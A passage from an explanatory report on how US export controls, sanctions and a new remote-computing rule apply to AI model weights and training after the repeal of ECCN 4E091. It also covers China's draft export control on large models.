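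An exporter can usually send EAR99 items without a license, even to China. The main exceptions are in part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports according to who will receive an item and what they will do with it. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the weights will be used to develop chemical or biological weapons, and similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles. Another section restricts exports to military-intelligence agencies in China and several other countries. For many companies on the Entity List, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR.

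The table shows how this changes the result for a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It assumes that no exclusion from 4E091 applied, that the weights are now EAR99, and that the exporter knows of no prohibited use beyond any stated in the table.

| Recipient of the weights | Under 4E091 as written | Now |
|---|---|---|
| French company with ordinary servers | License needed | No license |
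| Hospital in Warsaw | License needed, presumption of denial | No license |
| Chinese retailer on no restricted list | License needed, presumption of denial | No license |
| Company whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR | License needed | License needed |
| Chinese military-intelligence agency | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed |
| University in North Korea | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed |

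The third row shows the largest change for the risks that BIS described in 2025. The old control depended on the model, so it applied even if the buyer's purpose was innocent. Most of part 744 instead depends on what the exporter knows. An exporter can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts, but a buyer that hides its intentions well may get the weights lawfully. If the buyer then passes them to a weapons laboratory, it violates the EAR, but the laboratory already has a copy.

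The Entity List can be hard to apply when a listed company owns the buyer. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the restrictions on certain listed parties to companies in which they hold at least half the ownership. It then suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions do not automatically cover an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, though an exporter who sees such a connection should ask where the weights are going. If BIS lets the suspension expire, exporters will have to trace a buyer's owners before sending anything.

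Since the repeal, an American developer also no longer needs a license under 4E091 to give a visiting Swiss professor a copy of its weights, or to keep a copy in Paris on servers that would have failed the security standards. It may still want to meet those standards for its own protection.

### Training models for companies in embargoed countries

On the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, it also published a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. In the statement, BIS explained how part 744 could already apply to such training when someone knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement did not add an entry to the control list.

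BIS described three situations that might require a license: a company exports chips to a foreign cloud provider that would use them for the training, a provider that already has the chips starts using them for the training, or an American helps with the training, for example under contract. The third may require a license even if the weights are outside the EAR, because part 744 also restricts what US persons do to support these uses. An American engineer at the Abu Dhabi developer from the earlier examples could therefore need a license to work on a model, even though her employer could send the finished weights abroad without one.

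The policy statement partly overlaps with red flag 28. It has no minimum number of operations, whereas red flag 28 applied only to models that met the description in 4E091. But red flag 28 covered customers from every country outside the short list of partners, whatever they wanted the model for. For example, a provider in Virginia that trains a large model for an Indian retailer no longer has a special reason to ask whether the weights will leave the country.

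BIS also warned foreign companies that it could add them to the Entity List for training of this kind. The threat of listing gives BIS some influence over data centers abroad, even where it would struggle to prove that a particular transfer needed a license.

### Sanctions

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions under a body of law separate from export controls. Sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing with people and organizations on the office's main blocking list, wherever they are located. Broader embargoes cover most business with Iran, Cuba and North Korea. A developer therefore has to check a buyer against both Treasury's and BIS's lists.

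Sanctions can also cover services, which makes them wider than 4E091 in one respect. A blocked company that pays to query an American developer's model through an API is receiving a service, so the developer can violate sanctions even if no weights leave its servers.

### The new limits on remote computing

The main new control in the November 2026 rule is § 744.24. It requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews applications case by case. The control also covers related software and technology, but not the weights of models that run on the chips.

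"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the measure that BIS used for its chip quotas. Each chip in the earlier 50,000-chip cluster scored 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips, or 1.5% of the cluster. At 40% utilization, 750 chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take about ten and a half years to reach 10^26. BIS adds together the chips in "linked" facilities, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by combining several small data centers into one network.

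The new control therefore makes it much harder for a Chinese company to train a very large model abroad, but does little to stop the company from using a model someone else has trained. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, thirteen chips can hold the weights with a little room to spare. At that size, 750 chips could run dozens of copies without reaching the limit.

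A data center that already provided more than this to such companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license if it wants to continue. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It does cover later changes of use. For example, an operator in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers and then rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs a license, even though the original sale was lawful.

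Chips that have never left the United States seem to be outside the new control, because it applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company's California subsidiary could therefore still rent a large cluster in Virginia, train a model there and send the weights to Shanghai. Under 4E091, sending the weights would have required a license. Now it normally doesn't, unless part 744 or sanctions apply. If the same company got permission to train in Malaysia instead, the weights would generally be outside the EAR, because the rule that covered foreign-made weights is gone.

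Ordinary API access still does not require an export license in most cases. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download the software or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology. Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows BIS's older position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

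### China's draft control

A month before the United States dropped its control, China proposed one that also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In Announcement No. 48, dated 16 October 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The draft could therefore cover a leading model trained efficiently enough to stay below 10^26 operations. Like BIS, the ministries would exclude technology that is already public. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported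 for the state news agency Xinhua that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but API access would not. Publishing a restricted model would qualify for an automatic license, whereas BIS had required no license to publish. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but since 16 October they have already required exporters to register before transferring ownership of the listed technologies abroad, licensing them for use there, or letting a foreign party take control of the company that owns them.
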